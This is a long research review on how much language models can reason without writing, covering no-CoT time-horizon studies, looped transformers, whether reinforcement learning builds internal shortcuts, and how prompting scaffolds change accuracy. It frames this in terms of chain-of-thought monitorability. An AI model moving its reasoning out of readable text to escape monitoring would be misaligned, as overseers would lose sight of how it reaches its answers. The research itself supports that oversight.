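Serial depth is a property of a network's design and doesn't show how well the network uses its layers. Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured performance directly in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by asking 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), to answer questions without writing any reasoning. The 43 question sets covered mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-relevant skills.

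The researchers got most of these answers by asking for the answer alone. A model can ignore such a request and reason in writing anyway, so they also restricted the output format.

They estimated the difficulty of each question by how long it takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some of these times came from existing data or small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. Then they fitted a curve that relates a model's success rate to human time:

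ln(p / (1 − p)) = a × ln(t / T)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a question that takes a person time t, and a is a negative number that sets how quickly that chance falls as questions get longer. When t equals T, the right side is zero and p is 50%. T is called the model's time horizon.

GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled about every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. The researchers also measured difficulty by counting the tokens that an older reasoning model, o3-mini, wrote in its shortest successful attempt out of eight. Without writing out any working, GPT-5.5 could answer about half the questions for which o3-mini needed 1,500 tokens, or a page or two.

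METR's comparable horizon for software tasks, which puts no limit on how much models write, doubled about every 182 days. The two trends diverged after GPT-4. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning has been moving out of the text in newer models.

The three-minute estimate is uncertain, with an interval from under one minute to about an hour. Some questions test recall, where a person may need minutes to find a fact that a model retrieves at once. A reasoning model may also perform below its ability when it has to answer instantly, because it isn't used to doing so. Ward and colleagues treat their estimate as a lower limit on what a model could do without writing, and they don't claim that models use this ability when they are free to write.

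### GPT-6 Astra and a test that became too easy

Ward and colleagues projected from their trend that the horizon would reach about seven minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra probably passed that in 2026. The same group estimates the model's horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, but that range depends heavily on how they handled a test that had become too easy.

Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of questions in this test, compared with four for GPT-5.5. When a model succeeds at nearly every length of task, the data don't show where it starts to fail, and the fitted curve is almost flat. The curve for Astra's short answers put its success rate at 80% for one-minute tasks and 50% for tasks of two and a half hours. A slight change in the curve moves the 50% point a long way, and the researchers found no meaningful upper limit for that point when they repeatedly resampled the data.

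They therefore added ten imaginary sets of questions that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed Astra would get all of them wrong. The horizon fell from two and a half hours to about 19 minutes. With only three imaginary sets, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the estimate was 43 minutes. Removing the sets Astra had nearly mastered gave about nine minutes, but this estimate leaves out many of Astra's successes.

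A reader objected that the fitted curve didn't predict zero success, so that assumption must come from evidence outside the data. The researchers replied that Astra fails at some much shorter puzzles, so it would be surprising if it could do days of work without writing. That is reasonable, but it makes their figure partly a judgement. The 80% point changed less when they added the imaginary questions, moving from 60 to 90 seconds. The UK AI Security Institute independently estimated a 50% horizon of 30 minutes, using only mathematics.

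Raw scores avoid the problem of fitting a curve:

| Questions answered without writing | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64% | 89% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The comparison slightly favours Astra because its prompt was better at eliciting direct answers, but its gains on look-ups and pattern puzzles are too large to dismiss. Astra followed chains of up to ten look-ups without an error.

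The GPQA result also shows how quickly hard questions can become easy for models. Without written reasoning, the open-weight models that Ballon and colleagues tested got most of these questions wrong. Much of the written reasoning those models needed could be unnecessary for Astra.

But the horizon varies widely between tasks. The researchers could fit separate horizons for 16 sets of questions. These ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for detecting sabotage in records of an AI's actions, and nine were below six minutes. Human time measures several kinds of effort, including slow arithmetic and searching one's memory, whereas KenKen and Sudoku require trying a number, following its consequences and going back, so a model that can do a page of algebra without writing may still need to write out its working for a small puzzle.

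### Chains of facts

Subramani at first suspected that OpenAI had trained Astra on the test problems, so he wrote 24 new prompts by hand. Some of them chain together facts that the model has to recall. In one, the model has to identify the city where Einstein was born, the longest river flowing through it, the last national capital down that river, and the inventor that the capital's airport is named after. The answer is the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname.

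Subramani then shortened the chain by supplying the intermediate facts and ran each version 20 or 50 times. The software reported no reasoning tokens in any run.

| Where the chain starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |

Astra's accuracy fell as the chain got longer, as one would expect if it can work through only a limited number of dependent steps. Subramani puts that limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are rare, compared with two or three for Sol, Astra's predecessor. The prompts were few and informal, but the questions were new, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results.

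Subramani estimates that people who knew the facts would need less than two minutes to answer each question Astra missed. A model with a horizon of perhaps half an hour can therefore fail at two-minute questions if they require one look-up after another. The number of dependent steps is a better guide to whether a model needs to write than the time a person would take.

### Better prediction

One source of unwritten ability is ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a vast collection of text. Researchers measure its success by perplexity:

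perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the correct next token)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models with lower perplexity before further training reason better without written steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by the pseudonymous draganover, compiles evidence that the two are strongly correlated and argues that lowering perplexity reliably increases what a model can do without writing.

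Pretraining plausibly teaches models to calculate without writing out the steps, even when nobody is trying to train for it. Human text often gives a result without the working behind it. For example, a report states a total, a chess column gives the winning move, or a detective names the murderer. To predict such a result, the network has to do as much of the working as it can in its layers.

A correlation across models can't show how much perplexity contributes by itself, because models with lower perplexity usually also have more parameters, more layers and newer designs. OpenAI links reinforcement learning mainly to a model's control over what it writes in its trace. This leaves open whether specialised training itself adds to what a model can work out without writing.

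### Removing the written steps gradually

Developers can also train a model to do without its written steps. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber start with a model that has learned to write out its working. They delete the first part of the working from the training examples, train the model further, and repeat until only the question and answer remain. At each stage, the model has to learn to do only a little more of the calculation internally.

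GPT-2 Small, which has just 12 layers, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy when the written steps were gradually removed from its training data. Training on questions and answers alone failed beyond four digits. The larger Mistral 7B answered more than half of the GSM8K word problems without writing any steps. In 2026, theorists proved that transformers can learn through such gradual removal.

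The multiplication result is consistent with the limits on serial depth. A network can do most of the steps of multiplication in parallel, even though people write them out in sequence, and the problem belongs to TC⁰. GPT-2 Small already had enough layers, but it needed a training method that could find the right parameters. A model's ability to skip its written steps may therefore depend on its training as well as its size. The method also illustrates how researchers could demonstrate internal computation, by showing that the same model stays accurate on the same task after they remove its written steps.

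### Running the same layers again

A developer who wants more serial depth can run the same layers several times before the model produces a token. This design is called a looped transformer, and the resulting depth is called recurrent depth. Raschka, who writes books on language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which passes each token through the same 22 blocks of layers twice. It therefore applies 44 blocks but stores the parameters of only 22. Its developers found that more passes brought small gains and made training slower and less stable.

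Looping changes the depth of a forward pass, but a result from the top of the network still has to become a token before it can reach the bottom of the next pass. A "full-bandwidth transformer" avoids this by feeding the final activations for one token into the pass for the next. Its unreadable chain of operations can grow with the length of the text, so Redwood Research considers such designs much more worrying than a few loops.

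A model with more depth does not necessarily learn to reason in it. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, studied Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two opening blocks, four that repeat and two closing ones, so a run with r loops applies 2 + 4r + 2 blocks. They told the model to give only the answer to GSM8K problems and varied the number of loops.

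| Loops | Block applications | Writing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | None | 3.11% |
| 32 | 132 | None | 4.93% |
| 256 | 1,028 | None | 4.62% |
| 64 | 260 | Written steps | 24.87% |

The last figure uses strict scoring, and a more flexible method of reading the answers gives 38.13%. Under both methods, a few lines of text raised Huginn's accuracy far more than hundreds of additional block applications did.

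Lu and colleagues also looked for signs that Huginn calculates in steps. If it does, then in a sum such as 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate 6 should become prominent in the activations before the final 7. They translated the activations at each loop into a ranking of possible tokens and examined 67 sums that Huginn had answered correctly. Both numbers rose quickly in the ranking during the first loops, and the intermediate number did not rise before the final one. The translations also varied widely between blocks, so the method could have missed reasoning in another form. Huginn answered only 19% of such sums correctly, which makes it a weak model in which to look for hidden reasoning.

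By contrast, *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) describes a looped model that kept improving beyond 20,000 effective steps. With only 7 million parameters, it solved 97.9% of a collection of very hard Sudoku puzzles. In earlier looped models, later passes sometimes overwrote correct deductions or even undid a finished solution. Liu's model learns which earlier results to keep and how much of each update to apply. It is a small puzzle-solving model, not a language model, but it shows that a network can carry out very long calculations without text if its design and training support them.

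### How much of Astra's gain comes from its architecture

Shortly before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that it was a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes the statement and describes it as fairly reassuring, since two passes through 32 layers are no deeper than one pass through 64. Its guess is that Astra uses three or four loops.

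Raschka also thinks that better training methods and data explain most of Astra's performance and that looping helps only a little. In one recent comparison of models using equal compute per token, looped models needed about 7–18% less training compute to reach the same quality, a useful but modest saving. Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses loops, but Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

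Subramani is not convinced that greater intelligence alone explains Astra's extra look-ups, because some specific mechanism must allow them. That mechanism could be loops. In an ordinary transformer, if an early layer stores a fact, the network can't go back for it once the calculation has moved to higher layers. A second pass through the layers lets the network retrieve the fact, and carries forward far more information than a single written token could. Two models of equal depth could therefore differ greatly in how many facts they can chain together.

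The effect of depth may also be larger than "a factor of two" suggests. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that experiments on open-weight models indicated that having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with a doubling of the time horizon. If that held generally, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six, raising GPT-5.5's from three minutes to nearly 20. But the post notes that the experiments had several confounding factors, and repeated layers probably add less than new ones. Pachocki also compared Astra with GPT-4, not GPT-5.5, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much depth increased between GPT-5.5 and Astra, whose scores differ sharply.

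OpenAI's own study later in 2026 lists both lower perplexity and some architectural changes among the things that improve reasoning without writing. The remaining disagreement is about how much each contributes. Comparing Astra with Sol or GPT-5.5 can't resolve it, because those models may differ in data, size and training as well as in depth. A cleaner experiment would train models that differ only in their number of loops and test how well each follows chains of new facts. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind the time-horizon study, has asked whether OpenAI could increase Astra's number of loops with little or no retraining, and how much more Astra could then do before writing anything.

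## Whether specialised training creates streamlined internal pathways

Pretraining and extra layers can both increase how much a model works out before it writes anything. The argument against scaffolds relies instead on specialised training. Its second premise is that this training gives a model an efficient internal route to its answers, which a scaffold could then disrupt.

Researchers sometimes infer something like this premise from how models respond to prompts. Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025), in *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, found that small models did about as well on GSM8K with the bare question as with step-by-step instructions or worked examples, and often better. They suggest that recent training has "already embedded reasoning capabilities". But a model given only the question can still write out its reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous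 reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, asked 29 open-weight models for the final answers to GSM8K questions without saying whether to show working. Nearly every reply was longer than 16 tokens, far more than a numerical answer requires. Prompts may make little difference to accuracy because the models write out their reasoning under all of them.

### Three meanings of "streamlined"

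The premise could refer to three different results of training:

- Deeper computation: the model completes more dependent steps in each forward pass.
- Shortcuts: the model goes straight from a familiar kind of problem to its answer and skips the steps in between.
- Practised writing: the model has become better at choosing what to write next, but still works through the text.

These make different predictions.

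| | Accuracy without writing | Length of traces | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper computation | Rises, even on new kinds of problem | Can shrink | More intermediate results appear in the activations without being written |
| Shortcuts | Rises on familiar problems only | Shrinks on familiar problems | The answer no longer depends on intermediate results |
| Practised writing | Hardly changes | Stays the same or grows | Changes mainly affect how the model continues the text |

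A model could have all three, but only deeper computation and shortcuts would let it reach the answer without using its written reasoning. The argument against scaffolds depends on the model being able to do this.

### Answers without writing, before and after training

The most direct test for deeper computation is to compare one model's accuracy before and after reasoning training when it can't write out its working. The answers must be forced, with no room for the model to write anything else, because simply asking for the answer alone isn't reliable enough. Ariel and colleagues told their 29 models not to show any working under any circumstances, and the models still answered at length a third of the time.

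The choice between requested and forced answers can change the result considerably. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode off. On competition mathematics, asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over its requested answers, but by 16.0 points over its forced answers. Someone who relied on requested answers would have mistaken written reasoning for reasoning within the forward pass. This error would be especially likely when comparing a model before and after reasoning training, because that training can make a model write more without being asked.

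No study appears to have compared forced answers from the same model before and after reasoning training. The time horizons that Ward and colleagues measured come from models that also differ in size, data and design, so they can't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment, in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They used three Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode that users can switch off. When it is off, the software inserts an empty reasoning section and the model goes straight to its reply, where it can still include working. Zhu and colleagues trained the models by reinforcement learning with thinking off, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. The models could have improved by calculating more in each forward pass.

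All three models wrote longer replies as their accuracy rose. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B, the largest, rose from 17% to 43% on 90 AIME problems, while its average reply grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Words and phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" became ten times as common.

To find the source of the gain, Zhu and colleagues identified eight directions in each layer that separated the original model's activations with thinking on from those with thinking off. Resetting the trained 8B model's activations along these directions to the original model's values removed 75% of the gain. The researchers also amplified the changes training had made to the model's parameters. The model then began to write the marker that closes a reasoning section, even though it had not opened one. Its accuracy peaked at 72%, just below the 74% the original model scored with thinking on.

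Training therefore mostly reactivated a way of reasoning in writing that the model already had. Its ability to reason without writing may also have improved, but that could explain only a small part of the gain.

### What reinforcement learning changes

If reinforcement learning mainly teaches practised writing, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should already be able to carry out the individual steps, but would use them at the wrong times or too rarely. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by trying to rebuild reasoning models from their base models.

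The researchers first sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 types, based on the activations behind them. For each type, they found a direction that made the base model write that type of sentence when added to its activations. They then ran the base model on problems. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, they used the reasoning model's activations to choose which direction to add.

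For four reasoning models trained only by reinforcement learning, steering the base models recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning models, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. The researchers had to steer only 5–12% of the tokens. Steering raised the largest base model, with 32 billion parameters, from 69.5% to 95.5% on GSM8K, compared with 97.2% for its reasoning counterpart. In the two models they checked, adding random directions instead gave worse results than leaving the base model unaided.

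The method recovered only about 11% of the gap for five models that had learned wholly or partly from worked solutions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitating a teacher can give it new ones. This matters for the argument against scaffolds because many "specialised" models have learned from worked solutions. But the low figure may mean that the method failed to find the right directions. And a new skill isn't necessarily a more direct route, since models that imitate DeepSeek-R1 also learn to write long traces.

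The method recovered less than 76% of the gap in some cases. On the two sets of competition problems, it recovered only 49–60% for the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, so part of what these models learned could be something other than timing.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, replaced tokens instead of altering activations. Reinforcement learning had raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way raised accuracy to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. It also nearly doubled the average response length, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504.

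The trained model processed the whole text before each substitution, so the words it substituted could have carried the results of better internal calculations. That can't explain why the base model's accuracy rose to 13.2% when Zhang and colleagues made it begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. The word contains no information about the problem, but it evidently led the base model to work in a better way.

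Other studies find that base models can already solve many of the problems that training seems to teach them to solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The earlier version solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and 23.5% of its single attempts were correct. According to *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), models use their more successful solution patterns more often after reinforcement learning.

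Longer training can add more than this. In another experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, short training mostly taught the model the required answer format. A further 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under grading that ignored the format, which suggests a modest improvement in its reasoning.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) is one of the few studies to follow a model's activations over the course of training. Bangera and Gupta used 13 saved versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small open-weight model. They planted arithmetic errors in its solutions to GSM8K problems and trained probes to detect them from the activations. For one type of error, the probes' AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout training, with no clear trend, and it was equally stable for the other two types. Another probe could tell early versions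 of the model from late ones with an AUC of 0.93 at the final answer, but did little better than chance at the reasoning steps.

This fits the idea that training changed the model's output more than its internal arithmetic, but the evidence is limited. The model's accuracy rose by only 3.3 percentage points, so there may have been little internal change to find. The first saved version came after 200 training steps, so Bangera and Gupta would have missed any earlier change. A model could also get better at chaining calculations without representing errors any differently.

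The main problem with the second premise is that reasoning models usually write more than the models they came from. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer responses as its accuracy rose, and Zhu and colleagues' models did the same even with their thinking mode off. If training had mainly built internal pathways, the written work should have become less necessary. Most of the evidence suggests that training moved work into the text instead.

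### Whether domain tuning creates shortcuts

Domain-tuned models may be more likely to use shortcuts, because they are trained on many similar problems, often with only a question and a reply for each. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, trained four open-weight reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each reply contained a short explanation and the final answer, but no separate reasoning section.

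Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, stopped writing reasoning traces for chemistry questions, but their accuracy on new chemistry questions rose from 29% and 34% to between 51% and 54%. This seems to be what the shortcut reading predicts.

Part of the rise has a simpler explanation, because a model that skips the trace can't leave it unfinished, as each model did in 27% of its chemistry replies before the training. The training replies also included explanations, so the models may have moved some of their reasoning from the trace into the visible reply. The experiment therefore removed the separate reasoning section without forcing the models to answer directly.

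Twist and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-8B on the same questions, with reasoning traces written by GPT-5-mini added to about 90% of them. This copy wrote a complete trace for 99% of the test questions and scored 50.8%, compared with 54.1% for the copy that wrote none. For a Llama model, the scores were 55.3% with traces and 54.5% without. Both differences are well within the margin of error for a test of 256 questions. After domain tuning, writing a separate trace seems to have made little difference to accuracy on this kind of question.

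Twist and colleagues don't break the chemistry scores down by difficulty, so it is unclear whether accuracy held up on the harder questions, where a shortcut would be most likely to fail.

The models were also tested outside chemistry. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 95% to 80%, and the share of replies with a complete trace fell to 60%. Of the remaining replies, 22% of the total had an empty trace and 18% had an unfinished one. These figures don't show that the model needed the missing traces. Replies with a complete trace were correct 98% of the time, which accounts for 59 of the 80 percentage points. If no reply with an unfinished trace was correct, then more than 90% of those with an empty trace were, and unfinished reasoning would explain most of the loss. Even this high score wouldn't show that the model took an internal shortcut, because it may have put its working in the visible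 reply.

Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, used training data that contained bare answers. Sheikh first trained copies of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on correct solutions that the model itself had written. This raised the share of replies in which it opened a reasoning section from 39% to 100%. When Sheikh opened the section for it, its accuracy on competition problems was about 95% both before and after this training, so the training had made the model reason in writing more often without making it reason better.

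One copy had seen 579 solutions about eight times each, and another had seen 4,480 solutions once each. Sheikh then trained both briefly, at a deliberately high learning rate, on puzzles with answers but no reasoning. Even with the reasoning section opened for it, the copy that had seen repeated solutions fell from 95.4% to 22.5% accuracy, while the other stayed at 94.8%. When its written reasoning broke down, the first copy had no internal route to fall back on, even though one might expect repetition to produce an efficient one. A few more updates on worked solutions restored most of the accuracy lost in such tests, so the brief training had suppressed the ability to reason in writing rather than erased it.

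Shortcuts that researchers deliberately train into a model may not transfer well either. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes a transformer that learns to work with fewer and fewer written steps. As it drops these steps, its accuracy falls on test questions generated differently from the training questions, as one would expect if the shortcut works mainly on familiar problems.

### The best case for the premise

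Training can create internal routes when developers design it for that purpose. GPT-2 Small learned to multiply long numbers without writing out the steps when researchers gradually removed those steps from its training data. The survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) describes several other methods, including CODI, in which a single model learns both to write out its reasoning and to answer without it. Training makes the model's activations just before a direct answer resemble those just before an answer that follows written reasoning.

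*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained in a related way roughly matched written reasoning on questions that combine two facts, and answered faster. On grade-school mathematics, it scored about 8% higher than other methods that avoid written reasoning. These results show that streamlined pathways are possible, but not that ordinary reasoning training produces them, because that training usually rewards a correct answer however much the model writes.

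Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's direct answers when it has no opportunity to write out its reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) compared models trained to reason before answering with models trained to answer immediately. On tasks where the reasoning scored low on both of the paper's measures of its importance, the two groups' final accuracy differed by about 5 percentage points on average. On tasks where it scored high on either measure, the gap was 18 points. This suggests that for some tasks, training can store nearly all of the improvement in the model's parameters, and the written reasoning is largely redundant.

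*The Weight of Silence* (2026) supports the same conclusion with an experiment on a chess model that had learned to use unwritten "thoughts", activations fed back into the network in place of written steps. Interventions before and after reinforcement learning indicated that neither version relied on the specific content of these thoughts. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning did not mainly improve the calculation the model performs when choosing a move. This is good evidence that the parameters themselves improved, but a chess model with unwritten thoughts is very different from a reasoning model that writes thousands of words.

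Defenders of the premise can also cite cases where training shortens a model's written reasoning. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model received several candidate solutions to a problem and had to produce a final answer. During reinforcement learning, its written reasoning quickly shrank, often to little more than a repetition of the instructions. A version trained to answer without reasoning was only slightly less accurate. But the candidate solutions already contained the reasoning, so the model could use those steps instead of writing its own. The paper gives this as the likely reason for the short output, and notes that other reasoning models write more as training continues.

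A trace can become shorter because training removed text that never affected the answer, or because the model now performs necessary steps in its activations. Only the second would be a streamlined pathway. Researchers could distinguish the two by deleting the same kinds of steps from traces the model produced before the shortening. If its accuracy did not drop, those steps were already redundant.

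The most intuitive support for the premise comes from familiar questions. R1's answers to easy exam questions could be read from its activations almost from the start, which looks like recall. But the experiment did not compare R1 with its base model, and R1 may have been able to recall these answers before any reasoning training, because pretraining teaches models many facts.

### How to measure a streamlined pathway

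No study appears to have measured directly whether specialised training creates a streamlined pathway. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) comes closest to measuring how compact a model's internal path is. Anderson recorded the activations of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, as they wrote out their reasoning, and counted how many dimensions were needed to capture 95% of the variation. For legal questions, the number fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one, while for mathematics it was 501 in both.

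The result for law comes from comparing models of different sizes, not one model before and after specialised training. Anderson takes it to mean that the larger model follows a more compact and regular path. But a path that varies in fewer dimensions may have just as many steps, and both models were writing throughout.

A direct test would compare three copies of one base model: one left unchanged, one given reasoning training, and one given the same amount of additional training on ordinary text. Researchers would force all three to answer immediately on chains of one to ten look-ups through newly invented facts, and on new problems of the kinds used in the reasoning training. Each copy should first briefly practise answering this way, so that an unfamiliar format doesn't lower its score.

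If training had deepened the internal computation, the reasoning model would follow longer chains of invented facts than the other two models. If training had created shortcuts, the model would improve on familiar kinds of problem but not on the invented chains. If training had improved only the written reasoning, the model's advantage would largely disappear when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning, and return when it could write freely.

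The researchers would also need to examine the route the model takes to its answer. They could patch the activations for each intermediate result, one layer at a time, and see where this changes the answer. Probes alone would not show which results the model uses. A more efficient route would complete the same look-up in fewer layers, or no longer depend on an intermediate result that the earlier copy of the model needed. Repeating the patching with a scaffold in the prompt would show whether the scaffold makes the model stop using that route, as the third premise claims.

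## How scaffolds change the accuracy of specialised models

The claim that a scaffold steers a model away from a better method matters only if scaffolds lower accuracy. Researchers can test this without looking inside the network, by giving a model the same problems with and without the scaffold and counting the correct answers. The results depend heavily on the kind of scaffold. Examples written by other people have caused the clearest large drop in a specialised model's accuracy, while a plain request to think step by step usually changes little.

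### Borrowed examples and the model's own

Pushkin and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, on GSM8K's roughly 1,300 test problems. They used three small models from 2024, none of which is a reasoning model like DeepSeek-R1. Mathstral-7B is tuned for mathematics, and the other two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, are general-purpose models.

The free-form prompt contained only the problem. In a second condition, the researchers wrote "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's reply and let it continue. In the others, they put between 1 and 16 solved problems before the question. Some of these used the solutions supplied in GSM8K's training set. The rest used the model's own solutions to training problems, which the researchers kept only if the final answer was right. They chose examples at random and averaged each result over ten runs.

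| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Examples from the dataset | 72.0–74.2% | 81.3–87.6% | 78.0–80.3% |
| The model's own free-form solutions | 81.6–83.6% | 89.4–89.6% | 72.8–77.7% |
| Its own solutions, written after "Let's think step by step" | 84.8–85.5% | 91.1–91.6% | 81.1–84.4% |

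The ranges cover prompts with different numbers of examples. For the dataset examples, they also cover prompts with and without an instruction on how to format the answer.

Mathstral's accuracy fell by at least 9.6 percentage points with examples from the dataset, but by only 0.2 points, or about three problems, with sixteen of its own solutions. Both kinds of example make the prompt longer and impose a structure from outside, so neither factor can explain most of the larger drop. The two kinds differed in whether the solutions came from the dataset or from Mathstral itself.

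The step-by-step sentence raised Mathstral's accuracy by 2.3 points. In Pushkin and colleagues' experiment, the sentence helped all three models, but they predict that free-form prompts will eventually do better than such sentences as models improve.

Llama gained from every scaffold. It tends to answer first and reason afterwards, and a model that does this benefits from almost anything that reverses the order. In one problem, someone has 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water, spills one litre, and adds the rest to 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. Given only the problem, Mathstral worked through numbered steps to the correct answer, 15 litres of water. Llama opened with "16 liters", reached 15 in the explanation that followed, subtracted the spilled litre a second time, and finally repeated its wrong answer. The researchers chose this problem to bring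 out the difference, and they note that Llama sometimes writes good solutions without being asked.

The contrast between Mathstral and Llama fits the idea that specialised training makes borrowed examples harmful, but it can't establish that idea, because the two models come from different developers and differ in much more than their mathematical training. Running the same prompts on the general-purpose model that Mistral built Mathstral from would be a better test.

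### How much of Qwen's loss was formatting

Qwen's results are harder to interpret. Pushkin and colleagues extracted answers from the solutions in two ways. They either used a rule to find the last number after four hash signs, which is how GSM8K marks its answers, or prompted the model again to return only its final answer as a number.

With one dataset example and no format instruction, the same Qwen solutions scored 3.0% by the rule and 86.9% by the prompt. The rule found no valid answer in 96.5% of cases because Qwen hadn't learned to use the hash signs from a single example. Nearly all of the drop in the rule's score therefore came from formatting rather than worse reasoning.

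The rule also makes extra examples look far more useful than they are, because the examples taught Qwen where to put its answer. As the number of examples increased from 1 to 16, Qwen's score under the rule rose from 3.0% to 81.1%, while its score under the prompt fell from 86.9% to 84.5%.

The headline comparison has a similar problem. In the text of their paper, Pushkin and colleagues report that Qwen's accuracy with dataset examples is at most 83.4%, which is 5.2 points below its accuracy with the free-form prompt. But 83.4% is only the best score with a format instruction and extraction by the rule. Their full results include a score of 87.6%, for four examples with no format instruction and answers extracted by the prompt, which reduces the smallest loss to one point, or about 13 problems. The choice of combination hardly matters for Mathstral, which scores 74.1% with a format instruction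 and extraction by the rule, and 74.2% at best with any combination.

Adding the format instruction to the four-example prompt lowered Qwen's accuracy from 87.6% to 82.8%, even though a valid answer could be extracted from all but 0.2% of the solutions. This drop was larger than the one caused by the four worked examples. The same instruction raised Mathstral's accuracy slightly, from 72.1% to 73.7%.

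Extraction can't explain Mathstral's loss of accuracy either, because at most 0.6% of its answers were invalid when the prompt extracted them. This loss is the best evidence that a scaffold can reduce a specialised model's accuracy. But it comes from one domain-tuned model and one set of grade-school problems, so it may not apply to reasoning models.

### Examples and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's warning against using examples with R1 is probably the best-known claim of this kind. Ariel and colleagues include it in a list of published findings about who benefits from prompting techniques, and note that DeepSeek didn't say what it compared the examples with or how many prompts it tried. DeepSeek presumably knows its model well, but readers can't tell from the warning how much the examples reduced performance.

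*Absurd World* (2026) tests models on deliberately absurd versions of everyday situations. An updated version of R1 answered every question correctly without examples. With examples, its accuracy ranged from 88% to 98% across the seven sets of rules and averaged about 92%.

General-purpose models also lost accuracy in this test, some of them much more than R1. On one set of rules, Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89% to 67%, and Google's Gemma-2-27B scored 7% with examples. Qwen2.5-72B stayed nearly perfect. If examples can hurt models that have had no special training in reasoning, such training isn't needed to explain R1's loss.

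By contrast, *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding either "Let's think step by step" or five worked examples raised accuracy in 72% of cases. The study tested five smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, and two similar models from other developers, on six sets of mathematics problems. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 3 with the bare question, 17 with one worked example and 13 with five.

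These gains are large partly because the starting scores were so low. The smallest model solved only 5.7% of GSM8K problems when given just the question. On the AIME, the 32-billion-parameter model wrote phrases such as "Wait" an average of 414 times per problem, which suggests it was stuck in a loop. Five examples reduced the average to 2.6. On a different set of competition problems, many traces stopped within 30 tokens. A model that loops or stops early can improve a lot when it is shown a finished solution.

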